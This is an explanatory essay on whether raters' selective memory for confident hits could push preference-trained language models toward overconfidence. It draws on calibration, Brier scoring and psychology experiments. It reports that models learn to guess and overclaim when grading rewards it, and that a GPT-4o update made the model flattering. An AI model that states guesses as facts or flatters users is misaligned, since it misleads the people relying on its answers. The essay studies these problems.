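# How evaluators' selective memory for confident hits could train models toward overconfidence

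## The hypothesis, and how models learn from human preferences

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often sound more confident than their accuracy warrants. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes an extreme case from a guessing game with hand-drawn sketches. Google's Gemini predicted it would identify about 10 of 20 sketches. On average it identified fewer than one, but afterwards it estimated that it had identified more than 14.

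Overconfidence means stated or implied confidence higher than the rate of being right. A model's wording shows it by overclaiming, which means presenting a guess as a fact or unfinished work as done. Developers shape that wording partly by asking people which answers they prefer, so those people's habits can end up in the model. An evaluator here is anyone whose judgment of an answer or a forecaster has consequences: a user, a pundit's audience, or a rater (a person paid to compare or score model answers for training).

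Selective memory is one habit that might do harm. A commentator who flatly predicts a market crash and gets it right (a hit) can live off that call for years, while the crashes that never came (misses) may slip from the audience's memory. If the people who judge model answers remember in the same way, training on their judgments could teach a model to claim more than it knows. The hypothesis is a chain of four links:

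1. Evaluators remember confident hits better than confident misses.
2. They therefore overrate confident sources.
3. Raters of model answers do the same.
4. Training turns their judgments into a model that overclaims.

The first link needs some care. Suppose a forecaster makes ten predictions and six come true. An evaluator who remembers all six hits but only two of the four misses recalls six out of eight, or 75% instead of 60%. Forgetting of this kind flatters a cautious forecaster as much as a bold one. For evaluators to credit the bold forecaster with the better record, they must forget confident misses more readily than hedged ones, or remember confident hits especially well. (A hedge is wording that lowers stated certainty, such as "I'm not sure, but".)

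The calibration hypothesis holds that confident speakers lose credibility once listeners see that they are wrong. This counts against the second link, but both can be true, because people may well punish the misses they notice and forget the rest. Whether confidence helps or hurts a speaker's credibility would then depend on how many misses people notice.

### Calibration and overconfidence

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the speaker is right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains it with a weather forecaster, an example from a 1982 paper by Dawid. It should rain on about 30% of the days when the forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, and the same should hold for every other percentage.

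Most people fall well short of that. *Probability and Predictions* (Alexander, 2017) summarised experiments in which people answered true/false trivia questions and then said how sure they were.

| Stated confidence | Stated chance of being wrong | Share of answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 in 100 | about 80% |
| 99.999% | 1 in 100,000 | about 85% |
| 99.9999% | 1 in a million | about 95% |

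A coin flip gets half of true/false questions right, so the people in the first row did know something. But they got about one answer in five wrong, when they had expected to get one in a hundred wrong. In the last row, the error rate was about 50,000 times what people had claimed.

Good calibration does not require much knowledge. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but gives no indication of which days are more likely to be rainy. *Calibration in Context* (2026) separates miscalibration from discrimination, the ability to tell likely cases from unlikely ones. A model could therefore lose its overconfidence by stating lower confidence, without learning anything new, or learn a great deal and still be overconfident.

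Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, distinguish the probabilities that a language model assigns to its possible outputs from the confidence it expresses in words. The hypothesis concerns the words, since these are what a rater sees. The best-known evidence that later training can damage calibration concerns the probabilities. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's 2023 plots for its model GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The model's probabilities were well calibrated after pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, but less so after reinforcement learning, in which it learns from rewards for its answers. The plots do not show which part of the later training was responsible.

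### From two answers to a trained model

Preference training means training a model on people's choices between answers, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Suppose a model is asked when a small museum opened. It produces two answers, "The museum opened in 1911" and "I'm not sure, but I think it opened in 1911", and a rater picks one. Developers use many thousands of such picks to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a rater would choose. The reward model gives each answer a single score, and the usual training formula raises the picked answer's score relative to the other's. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and each round of training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

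Both answers about the museum give the same date, so raters can only choose between them by their wording. If raters favor the answer without the hedge, the reward model will tend to score unhedged answers higher, even when the date is wrong.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set the pattern for preference training with OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired 40 contractors to write example answers and rank the model's outputs, and they trained the reward model on rankings for about 33,000 prompts. Raters preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many. InstructGPT was also more truthful. On tasks where the answer should rest only on text supplied by the user, it made up information 21% of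 the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. This result is evidence against the claim that preference training simply makes models less truthful, but a model may make fewer errors and still state the remaining ones too firmly.

A pick does not directly show whether an answer is true. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, stresses that the "chosen" answer is merely better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong. Not all picks come from paid raters. Some applications show users two answers and record the choice, and many collect a thumbs up or thumbs down. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* confirms that the company uses such clicks in training and concedes that one update relied too much on short-term feedback. That update, released on 25 April 2025, made the model markedly more flattering; according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025),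 the company began to withdraw it three days later. Although flattery is a different fault from overclaiming, the episode bears on the fourth link because it involved a widely used product and feedback that people give before they have had much chance to find out whether an answer was any good.

The third link is less straightforward than it looks, because raters often compare two answers from the same model. A high opinion of that model raises the rater's view of both answers equally, so it favors neither. In these comparisons, selective memory can affect the choice only if it has led the rater to believe that firmly worded answers tend to be right.

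*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) offers some support for a mechanism of this kind. It proposes that raters judge behaviour by what they believe the system can do. In its example, a car can take a short road along a cliff edge or a longer road inland. Someone who thinks the car drives perfectly will prefer the cliff road, but if the car is mediocre at driving, training on that preference may send it over the edge. In a human study, simple priming changed people's beliefs about a system's abilities, and their preferences changed too. However, the theory deals with systems that take actions, and applying it to the wording of answers is conjecture.

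Raters' preferences may also be less settled than the procedure assumes. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often construct a preference on the spot from whatever is salient. When they removed the least consistent raters from their data, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They accept that clear differences in quality probably produce stable preferences. But when raters choose between a firm answer and a hedged one on a matter they cannot check, their preference seems less likely to be stable, and a vague belief about confident speakers could influence it.

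Even a slight bias among raters could matter, because training keeps pushing the model towards higher scores. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found signs that standard pipelines magnify small quirks in the data this way.

Human preferences are no longer the only source of reward. The November 2026 version of Lambert's book treats preference training as one stage among several. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists two other sources now in use: answers that a program can check, as in mathematics and coding, and rubrics, lists of criteria that another model applies. Lambert says leading developers still highly value human preference data, although academic studies find that model-generated preferences work about as well.

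### Three causes, one symptom

Biased recall is only one possible cause of overclaiming in models. Even if raters forget nothing, a model can learn to overclaim because raters prefer confident wording when they judge an answer, or because the grading rules reward guessing.

The most common explanation is that raters prefer confident answers at the moment of judging. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters mark down answers that admit uncertainty, so models learn to produce whatever looks like knowledge, but it offers no data of its own. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously or assertively, had crowdworkers mark the errors, and checked 300 examples for each error type themselves. The crowdworkers missed more factual errors when the answer was assertive. They judged only the text in front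 of them, with no record of the model's past hits and misses to remember or forget. They seem to have used the confidence heuristic, the habit of taking a speaker's confidence as a sign of knowledge and accuracy. Selective memory might be one reason people have that habit, but an experiment of this design cannot show it.

Grading rules can encourage overconfidence even without human preferences. On a test that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess can only help. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) uses the example of guessing a stranger's birthday, where a random date has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring and admitting ignorance has none. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded this way. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI reports that its older model o4-mini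 answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and almost never abstained. The later gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined to answer the rest. Ranking by accuracy alone puts o4-mini ahead, even though it made nearly three times as many errors.

The same logic applies when the grade serves as the training reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, note that rewarding only correctness gives a lucky guess the same reward as a well-founded answer and treats an abstention like an error. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a penalty for mistakes in the question itself. For example, the instruction might be to answer only if more than 90% confident, because a mistake loses nine points, a correct answer earns one and "I don't know" earns zero. At exactly 90% confidence, the expected gain from answering is 0.9 − 0.1 × 9 = 0, so a model that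 is less confident does better to abstain.

Reviews of the field already separate the grading explanation from the one about raters, as *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) does. They tend to include biased recall in the rater explanation without distinguishing it, which is unfortunate because the remedies differ. A complete record of past hits and misses should help an evaluator whose memory is at fault, but it would do little for a rater who likes confident prose and never thinks about the record. A model that trains only on mathematics problems with an answer key can become overconfident with no rater involved, so only a change in the scoring will help there.

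### Scoring a stated probability

A grading rule can also be designed so that exaggeration brings no advantage. A scoring rule assigns a number to a stated probability once the outcome is known. It is proper if reporting one's true belief gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if every other report does worse.

The standard example is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the thing happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. The meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced it in 1950 with the aim, as *Classifier Calibration* (2021) recounts, of scoring forecasts without tempting the forecaster to distort them. (Brier's original version gives numbers twice as large.)

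Suppose the true chance that an answer is right is 0.7. A speaker who reports 0.7 has a gap of 0.3 when the answer is right and 0.7 when it is wrong. The average cost is

0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21.

A speaker who claims certainty and reports 1.0 pays nothing when right and a full point when wrong:

0.7 × 0² + 0.3 × 1² = 0.30.

In general, if the true chance is p and the speaker reports q, the average penalty is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term, here 0.21, comes from the uncertainty of the event itself, so changing the report doesn't affect it. The second term, here 0.3² = 0.09, is the penalty for misreporting, and it grows in the same way whether the speaker reports too much confidence or too little.

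Rules that look just as sensible can lack this property. If the penalty were the plain gap instead of its square, the honest report of 0.7 would incur an average penalty of 0.42 and the claim of certainty only 0.30, so exaggeration would score better. A rule that checks only whether the forecast fell on the right side of 50% is proper but not strictly so. As *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains, such a rule cannot distinguish two forecasts on the same side, so 0.7 and 1.0 earn the same score. The Brier score discourages exaggeration only if the record still includes the misses, which selective memory can remove.

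### Where the evidence touches the chain

Psychologists, economists and computer scientists have mostly studied different parts of the chain. Madey and Gilovich's diary experiments test the first link by examining which predictions people remember. Price and Stone's experiments address the second by testing whether people overrate the more confident of two stock advisers with the same record. Experiments with advisers who guess weights examine that link when errors are visible, hidden or costly to check, and so also test the calibration hypothesis. Research on baseball predictions on Twitter and Philip Tetlock's work on political experts study the second link outside the laboratory, among pundits with real audiences.

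Preference datasets provide evidence on the third link, though a rater's choice alone doesn't show whether it reflects memory or taste. Studies of people who use a model repeatedly test the first two links with a model as the source, including whether users remember its confident errors. Applying scoring rules to a record with missing errors takes only arithmetic, and shows how the first link could mislead even an evaluator who uses a proper scoring rule. Tests of reward models isolate the fourth link. Training with scoring rules also tests that link, by changing the reward and measuring whether the model's stated confidence changes with it.

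## Which predictions people remember: the diary experiments of Madey and Gilovich

Jeane Dixon, an American astrologer with a syndicated newspaper column, owed much of her fame to one prediction. In *Parade* magazine in May 1956, she wrote that a Democrat would win the 1960 presidential election and would die in office, "though not necessarily in his first term". After John F. Kennedy's murder in 1963, a biography of Dixon sold more than three million copies. She also made many wrong predictions. By 1960 she was predicting that Richard Nixon would win the election instead. She also expected a world war to start in 1958, the Vietnam War to end in 1966 and the Soviet Union to put the first people on the Moon.

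The mathematician John Allen Paulos coined the term "the Jeane Dixon effect" for the tendency of Dixon and her fans to promote her few hits and ignore her many misses. Part of the effect comes from publicity, since a reader who has heard only about the Kennedy prediction has a distorted picture of Dixon's record without having forgotten anything. Selective memory contributes only if people see both hits and misses and then forget the misses more often. To test this, researchers have to control what people see.

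### The dream diary

*Effect of Temporal Focus on the Recall of Expectancy-Consistent and Expectancy-Inconsistent Information*, by the psychologists Madey and Gilovich (1993), reports four experiments on why folk beliefs, such as the belief that it always rains after you wash the car, survive so much evidence against them. Participants read what they took to be a student's diary, which described prophetic dreams and events from her days. Some events confirmed a dream and others disconfirmed it. For example, the student has "an ominous dream of terrible failure" and later asks a man out. In the confirming version he flatly refuses, and in the disconfirming version he says yes and she is thrilled.

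After a short distracting task, participants wrote down as many pairs of dreams and events as they could. *Psychological factors in precognitive dream experiences* (Watt, Ashley and colleagues, 2014) reports that they consistently remembered two or three times as many confirmed pairs as disconfirmed ones. Watt and colleagues repeated the test in Edinburgh with 85 people and almost the same diary, which contained eight dreams, four of which came true. Madey and Gilovich had checked in pilot work that the confirming and disconfirming events were equally vivid and memorable. The Edinburgh participants knew that a memory test was coming, read at their own pace and then played a word game for five minutes. On average they recalled 2.09 of the four confirmed pairs and 0.86 of the four disconfirmed pairs.

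Participants recalled about 52% of the hits and 22% of the misses. Their recall ratio, the chance of remembering a hit divided by the chance of remembering a miss, was therefore about 2.4. Someone who judged the dreamer only by the remembered pairs would conclude that about 71% of the dreams came true, when 50% did.

Belief in the paranormal made no detectable difference. The third of participants who believed in it least still recalled, on average, 2.11 confirmed pairs and only 0.71 disconfirmed ones. An evaluator may therefore misremember a forecaster's record without trusting the forecaster or wanting the forecaster to be right.

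The instructions may explain part of the gap. Watt and colleagues asked for each dream together with any event "relevant to the dream". A participant who remembered the happy date but saw no connection with a dream of failure could have left the pair out. Some of the missing pairs may be misses that participants never recognised as misses. The effect on a forecaster's reputation is the same, since a failure does no damage if nobody connects it with the prediction.

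### One-sided and two-sided events

Madey and Gilovich's main finding was that participants remembered confirming events better if they did not know when a predicted event was likely to happen. If they did know, their recall was more balanced. The fourth experiment also measured how long participants spent on each kind of event. When they did not know the timing, they spent longer on confirming events and remembered more of them, and both differences were smaller when they did. Much of the bias seems to arise while people are taking in the events, before they have had a chance to forget them.

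Madey and Gilovich explain the pattern by distinguishing one-sided from two-sided events. An event is one-sided if people notice it only when it turns out one way. For someone who believes that washing the car brings rain, rain soon afterwards is annoying and seems to confirm the belief, but a dry afternoon goes unnoticed, so the belief never clearly fails. A bet on Saturday's match is two-sided because the bettor can hardly overlook the result, win or lose, when the match ends. Attaching a date can turn a one-sided event into a two-sided one, since someone who expects rain "on Sunday" will notice if Sunday is dry.

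Dixon's prediction about the president's death was close to one-sided. It allowed for a second term, so for years no particular day would have shown it to be wrong. Her prediction of a world war had a deadline, and at the end of 1958 anyone who remembered it could see that it was wrong. If her admirers overlooked it anyway, as Paulos's label implies, selective publicity may explain more of her fame than selective memory does.

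The role of timing complicates the idea that memory favors confident forecasters. Bold forecasters often commit to details. If one predicts that "the market will fall by a third before October", the audience knows exactly when to check, whereas "the market could fall at some point" never clearly fails. Judged by timing alone, a bold forecaster's misses should often be easier to notice than a cautious one's. One-sided memory most benefits forecasters who sound certain but name no date, as in "a crash is coming".

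Language models give both two-sided and one-sided answers. When a user runs a model's code straight away, a failure is as visible as a success. Other answers may be one-sided in the opposite direction from Dixon's predictions, with misses more memorable than hits. If a model gives the right year for a museum's opening, the user copies it into a report and thinks no more about it, but a wrong year may lead to an embarrassing correction from a colleague. We can't tell from the dream diaries how often this happens, because their readers had nothing to lose from a failed prophecy.

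### Memory for one's own record

Walters and Fernbach (2021), in *Investor memory of past performance is positively biased and predicts overconfidence*, asked 144 experienced investors to list from memory the ten trades that had affected their portfolios most in the first half of 2020, then to compile the same list from their financial statements. The investors had forgotten 39.7% of the losing trades and 29.9% of the winning ones. They were therefore about 1.2 times as likely to recall a winning trade as a losing one, a much smaller ratio than in the dream diary. They also remembered individual trades as more profitable than they had been, and investors whose memories were more flattering expected to beat the market by a wider margin.

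In another experiment, some investors looked up the returns on the two investments that had affected their portfolios most in 2018, while a control group looked up only which sectors they had invested in. Those who looked up their returns expected to beat the market by 5.8 percentage points over the next year, compared with 9.2 points in the control group. This suggests that misremembering past returns contributes to overconfidence, though Walters and Fernbach concede that looking up the returns may simply have discouraged the investors or made it harder for them to brag. They also doubt that biased memory of past performance explains why people are too sure of their answers to trivia questions, the kind of human overconfidence most like a chatbot's.

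People can misremember their results in their own favor even when they receive regular, clear feedback. Huffman, Raymond and Shvets (2022), in *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory*, studied store managers who competed for bonuses in a quarterly tournament. The company sent every manager the full ranking each time, and managers reviewed the results with a superior. About two months after one ranking, the researchers offered managers $1.50 for recalling their place to within ten ranks. Among those who answered, 56% remembered a rank that was too good and 24% one that was too bad, and the average error was more than 30 places in the manager's favor. The best performers remembered their results accurately. Managers with flattering memories were more likely to be overconfident about the next tournament, and overconfidence persisted even among managers with long experience of the job.

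A quarterly ranking arrives on schedule and is fully two-sided, so the managers must have noticed their bad results. Their errors look self-serving, since they were least lopsided for a part of the bonus that depended on a whole group of stores and so reflected less on the manager personally.

Findings about how people remember the results of their own choices may not carry over to people who judge others. In *Investor Memory*, Gödker, Jiao and Smeets (2021) let participants choose between a risky stock and a safe investment, showed them the stock's results and tested their memory immediately or a week later. After a week, participants who had chosen the stock remembered 23% more gains and 10% fewer losses than had occurred. Those who had chosen the safe investment and only watched the stock showed no such bias. In a second experiment, the bias shrank and was no longer statistically significant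 when the researchers assigned the stock at random, though it may not have vanished. The same happened when they raised the payment for accurate recall from $8 to $50, so people may have been suppressing memories of the losses rather than permanently forgetting them.

A paid rater who compares two unlabelled answers is much like the participants who only watched. Neither answer reflects on the rater, who therefore has little reason to forget the bad ones. A user who chose a model, pays for it and has recommended it to colleagues is more like the investor who picked the stock, and might have a motive to forget its errors. A rater who defends an earlier choice could develop a similar motive. Such a bias can appear in less than a week. *'I would not have done that'* (Sawa, Cremer and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, with 500 participants in total, in which people selectively forgot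 their own unsuccessful guesses within minutes and were unaware of doing so.

Like pride, expectations can distort memory. In *Role of Expectancy Timing and Outcome Consistency in Expectancy-Guided Retrieval*, experimenters gave participants another student's grade report to remember and later led them to expect that the student would improve or decline. The expectation influenced what participants recalled when it was introduced halfway through the delay before the memory test or at the end of that delay. An evaluator who has come to expect good answers from a model might misremember its record in a similar way, even if pride plays no part.

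### Rehearsing successes

Repetition can also skew memory, and it could do so just as well for someone else's record. Conlon (2024), in *Memory Rehearsal and Belief Biases*, asked 370 people to name nine classes from high school or college, either four in which they had done well and five in which they had done poorly, or the reverse. Conlon then randomly assigned each participant to discuss either three of the successes or three of the failures with GPT-4, and participants knew the assignment was random.

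A week later, participants remembered 72.1% of the classes they had discussed and 45.9% of those they had not. Conlon also asked them to estimate what share of the original nine had been successes.

| Classes discussed | Successes as a share of classes recalled | Average estimate of the share of successes |
|---|---|---|
| Three successes | 62.7% | 61.8% |
| Three failures | 41.8% | 45.3% |

The true share was always 44% or 56%. Participants apparently made little or no downward correction for how easily the successes came to mind after they had recently talked about them, even though accurate estimates could earn them money. Warning people beforehand that they would face such questions did not help either.

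Talking about failures made them more memorable, so the mechanism does not depend on vanity. But vanity, or simple enjoyment, affects what people choose to talk about. When Conlon let people choose, 44.6% of those who had received no warning wanted to discuss their successes and 10.0% wanted to discuss their failures.

Publicity can therefore affect memory. Each time Dixon's admirers told the Kennedy story, they rehearsed a hit and made it easier to recall for anyone who had also heard about the misses. *Biased retellings of events yield biased memories* (2000) describes experiments in which people who wrote slanted letters about a story later had biased memories of it, even when the letters contained few specific details. Users of language models also tell each other stories about them. If they mostly repeat stories about impressive answers, they could overrate the model even if they have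 no stake in it. But stories about absurd errors also spread easily, and rehearsing those would have the opposite effect.

### When people remember the misses

In an earlier study, published in 1983, Gilovich found the opposite pattern among people who bet on football games. They remembered their losses better than their wins, having spent more time on the losses, explaining how a fluke had kept them from winning. Because bets are two-sided, it isn't surprising that they noticed the losses. But remembering misses doesn't guarantee an accurate view of the record. A gambler who remembers every loss as a near win can stay as confident as one who has forgotten them. Evaluators who remember a confident forecaster's errors could excuse them in the same way, leaving the forecaster with an inflated reputation.

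Surprise can also make events easier to remember. In one diary study, participants recorded events from their own lives and from the life of a friend or relative. In both cases, they remembered out-of-character events better. By that logic, an error by a forecaster with a reputation for being right should stand out. A confident miss should be especially memorable, because the forecaster had nearly ruled out what happened.

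It is hard to say which tendency would be stronger when people judge a model's answers. Readers of the dream diaries remembered the hits better, but they had only a few minutes with a stranger's dreams and no reason to care whether the dreams came true, while the gamblers had bet money on the result.

### The missing comparison

These studies make it plausible that people often remember hits better than misses, particularly when they don't know when to look for a miss. The experimenters varied whether an outcome fitted an expectation, or whether it was a gain or a loss, but not how confidently someone had predicted it. The hypothesis about overconfident models depends on how that confidence affects memory.

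A small change to the dream diary would test whether selective memory favors confidence. The student could state half of her premonitions with certainty and hedge the other half, with equal numbers of each coming true. If memory does favor confidence, the recall ratio should be higher for the firm premonitions. The result could go either way, because a firm prediction may lead readers to look harder for confirmation, but its failure is also more surprising. The closest evidence comes from Price and Stone, whose participants miscounted a confident stock adviser's correct calls.

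## Two stock advisers with the same record: the experiments of Price and Stone

In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (2004), the psychologists Price and Stone varied how confidently someone made a prediction, which the dream-diary experiments had not done. In three experiments, college students evaluated two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chance that various stocks would rise. One adviser gave moderate, reasonably well-calibrated estimates, while the other gave more extreme estimates and was overconfident.

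*WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors*, a press release from Stone's university, Wake Forest, adds that there were 24 stocks and that both advisers called the same number correctly. A call counts as correct here if the adviser puts the chance of a rise above 50% and the stock rises, or below 50% and it doesn't. An adviser who says 55% therefore gets the same credit as one who says 95% if the stock rises, and the same blame if it falls.

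In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser, and about two thirds would rather have hired that adviser. In the second and third experiments, an adviser's confidence also affected how knowledgeable the students thought the adviser was. In the third, they also credited the overconfident adviser with more correct calls, although both advisers had made the same number. Both beliefs were related to which adviser the students preferred.

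Price and Stone's experiments are the closest existing test of the idea that selective memory rewards confidence. Both advisers were wrong equally often, but the extreme adviser was more confident when wrong. If the students had noticed this and penalized it, they should have preferred the moderate adviser. Instead, they misjudged the record in the extreme adviser's favor, as the hypothesis predicts, though they may have miscounted for reasons other than forgetting.

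### What equal numbers of hits conceal

In an invented example, two advisers make the same calls on 24 stocks and are right about 15 of them. One always claims to be 95% sure and the other always claims to be 65% sure. Their success rate is 62.5%, so the second adviser is nearly calibrated and the first is badly overconfident.

| | Always 95% sure | Always 65% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Brier penalty for each hit | 0.05² = 0.0025 | 0.35² = 0.1225 |
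| Brier penalty for each miss | 0.95² = 0.9025 | 0.65² = 0.4225 |
| Average Brier score | 0.34 | 0.235 |
| Average gap, not squared | 0.39 | 0.46 |

The moderate adviser has a clearly better (lower) Brier score. Someone who knew nothing about stocks and said "50%" every time would score 0.25, which is also better than the overconfident adviser's score. The overconfident adviser's nine confident misses raise the score by more than the hits lower it.

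The difference can cost a client money. If a ticket costs 80 cents and pays $1 when the adviser's call is right, a client who believes the 95% figure will buy one for every stock, spending $19.20 and getting $15 back, while a client who believes the 65% figure won't buy any. But if the client only wants to know whether each stock will rise or fall, the two advisers are equally useful, and hiring the more confident one does no harm.

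The Brier score favors the moderate adviser, but a stock-by-stock comparison favors the overconfident one. Whenever the call is right, 95% is closer to the truth than 65%, so the overconfident adviser comes closer on 15 stocks and the moderate one on only nine. A student who kept a rough sense of who had done better on each stock could easily report that the confident adviser was right more often, without having forgotten anything, because they had judged who came closer more often instead.

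### Memory or inference?

The students probably didn't have an exact tally in mind when asked how many calls each adviser got right. They could have thought back over particular stocks. If confident misses came to mind less easily than hedged ones, they would have overestimated the confident adviser's total. Or they could have reasoned from a general impression: this adviser sounded sure, and people who sound sure usually know what they are talking about, so this adviser was probably right more often.

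Price and Stone favor the second account, the confidence heuristic, and build it into a quantitative model of how people evaluate advisers. In the model, people expect a more confident adviser to know more and make more correct calls. The model reproduces the basic pattern of the experimental results, which suggests that forgetting isn't needed to explain them. But forgetting could still play a part, since people who forgot confident misses would also overcount the confident adviser's correct calls and might prefer that adviser as a result. Students may also have liked the confident adviser first and overestimated the adviser's record because of that.

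Asking the students about each stock separately would help to distinguish these accounts. If the error comes from memory, their mistakes should cluster on the confident adviser's misses, which they would have forgotten or remembered as hits. If they are inferring the total from a general impression, they might recognise both advisers' misses equally well and still give the confident adviser a higher total. A second test would display the correct tally while the students choose an adviser. If their preference for the confident adviser disappeared, it would have depended on the wrong count, but if it persisted, it would need another explanation.

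An experiment published in May 2026 comes close to the second test. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026), people judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, saw an artificial adviser's answer and confidence, and then revised their own answer. Each participant spent 54 rounds with each of seven advisers. One adviser was designed to match the participant's accuracy but be 20 percentage points more confident on average. Participants saw the correct direction after every round, so they had many chances to learn that the extra confidence didn't come with greater accuracy. Advisers' average confidence still swayed them more than it should have.

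In a second experiment, Zonca and colleagues told participants in advance about each adviser's characteristics, including accuracy, so participants didn't need to remember the adviser's record. The errors persisted. They conclude that the errors come from how people process the information rather than from what they know. The experiment measured how far advice moved a single answer, not the adviser's reputation, but the result makes it harder to attribute the appeal of confidence mainly to forgotten misses.

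A confident adviser's appeal seems weaker when there is only one outcome to consider. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, asked 258 people to imagine acting on a single forecast about a stock, then told them the outcome. Participants gave the adviser an average credibility of 6.97 after an accurate forecast and 3.92 after an inaccurate one. It made no overall difference whether the adviser had given the stock a high chance of rising ("likely" or about 70%) or a low one ("unlikely" or about 20%). This doesn't cleanly compare levels of confidence, because a 20% chance of a rise is a firmer forecast than a 70% chance, but in the other direction. Still, participants took a conspicuous miss seriously when they had no other forecasts to track. Price and Stone's students judged each adviser on two dozen calls, which is more like judging a pundit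 or a chatbot.

### Why confidence passes for knowledge

Price and Stone set out to test the hypothesis that "consumers" of forecasts prefer forecasters who make extreme judgments. The hypothesis came from *Good probabilistic forecasters* (Yates, Price and colleagues, 1996), a paper on how consumers judge forecasters.

*Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) reports a suggestion by Keren and Teigen (2001) that extreme probabilities appeal to people because they draw sharper contrasts. This explanation doesn't require poor memory or mistaken inference. An adviser who says 95% for some stocks and 5% for others shows the client clearly which to buy, while one who says 55% and 45% gives little help in choosing. The preference is understandable, because clear distinctions are valuable if they are accurate.

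Sah and colleagues point out that this matters most for questions with two possible answers. A forecaster asked whether next year will be warmer than this one can stand out only by giving a probability close to 0% or 100%, while a forecaster asked how much warmer it will be can be very sure of an unremarkable answer, such as no change. Price and Stone's stocks could only rise or not rise, so their students may have preferred the extreme adviser partly for being decisive.

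An earlier theory views the confidence heuristic more favorably. Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018), in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, trace the heuristic to a theoretical paper by Thomas and McFadyen, which Price and Stone did not know about when they coined the same term. In that theory, people express confidence in proportion to what they know. If they also want the same outcome as their listeners, trusting the more confident person is an efficient way to pool information, because nobody has to explain their evidence, which may be hard to put into words.

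Pulford and colleagues tested this with faces. In a pilot study, people tried to match a police-style composite image to one of nine photographs. Those with a good likeness picked the right face 73% of the time and were on average 71% confident when they did. Those with a poor likeness picked it 7% of the time and were only 38% confident in the wrong faces they chose. Confidence was therefore a useful sign of accuracy. In the main experiments, pairs of people discussed their choices when only one of them had strong evidence, and both earned money for agreeing on the right answer. The results supported the heuristic because better evidence made people more confident, and their confidence persuaded their partners.

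Price and Stone deliberately removed this link between confidence and knowledge, and their students still relied on it. Pulford and colleagues object that research of this kind typically uses imaginary decisions with no money at stake, so people may be more careful when a bad adviser could cost them money. But when Zonca and colleagues paid participants for accuracy, the participants still gave too much weight to advisers' average confidence.

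Listeners who trust confidence also give speakers a reason to exaggerate it. In *Neural computations underpinning the strategic management of influence in advice giving*, 120 participants acted as advisers. They saw a grid of black and white squares showing how likely a coin was to be in the black urn rather than the white one, then advised a client. On average they expressed more confidence than the squares justified, and exaggerated more when the client was ignoring them than when the client had chosen them.

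### Uncertain advisers and uncertain advice

In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, Gaertig and Simmons (2018) found that people do not always prefer the more confident source, which is encouraging for honest forecasters. Their 11 studies, with 4,806 participants, distinguished between an adviser who seems unsure and advice that describes an uncertain event. In most of the studies, participants received advice, made their own forecast and rated the advice. In two, they chose between advisers.

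Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) gives examples from the sports forecasts. Some advisers flatly stated that the Chicago Cubs would win a baseball game. Others began with "I am not sure, but I think", and participants rated them lower. But participants rated advisers who gave the Cubs a 57% chance, or called them more likely to win, no lower than those who flatly predicted a win, and sometimes higher. The same was true of advisers who gave a range for the total score in a basketball game. When participants chose between two advisers, most leaned toward the one whose advice included uncertainty. However, they disliked the word "probably" when an otherwise confident adviser used it.

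These results can be reconciled with Price and Stone's because the two teams made different comparisons. Both of Price and Stone's advisers gave probabilities, and the students preferred the adviser whose probabilities were more extreme. Gaertig and Simmons compared probabilities with flat predictions. A person could, without contradiction, prefer "95%" to "65%" because it suggests more knowledge, and prefer "57%" to "will win" because anyone who follows baseball knows that no game is certain. The studies also differed in timing. Gaertig and Simmons's participants rated advice about games that hadn't been played yet, so they had no hits or misses to remember, and the findings are about what people like at the moment of judging.

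These experiments are relevant to raters, who also often judge an answer before they know whether it is right. The answer "I'm not sure, but I think it opened in 1911" uses almost exactly the wording that Gaertig and Simmons's participants marked down. "There is about a 70% chance that it opened in 1911" expresses doubt as a probability, which they did not penalise. If raters react the same way, preference training might discourage a model from sounding unsure of itself but not from stating probabilities. But people may expect uncertainty in a forecast of a ball game more than in an answer about a historical date, so the result may not carry over.

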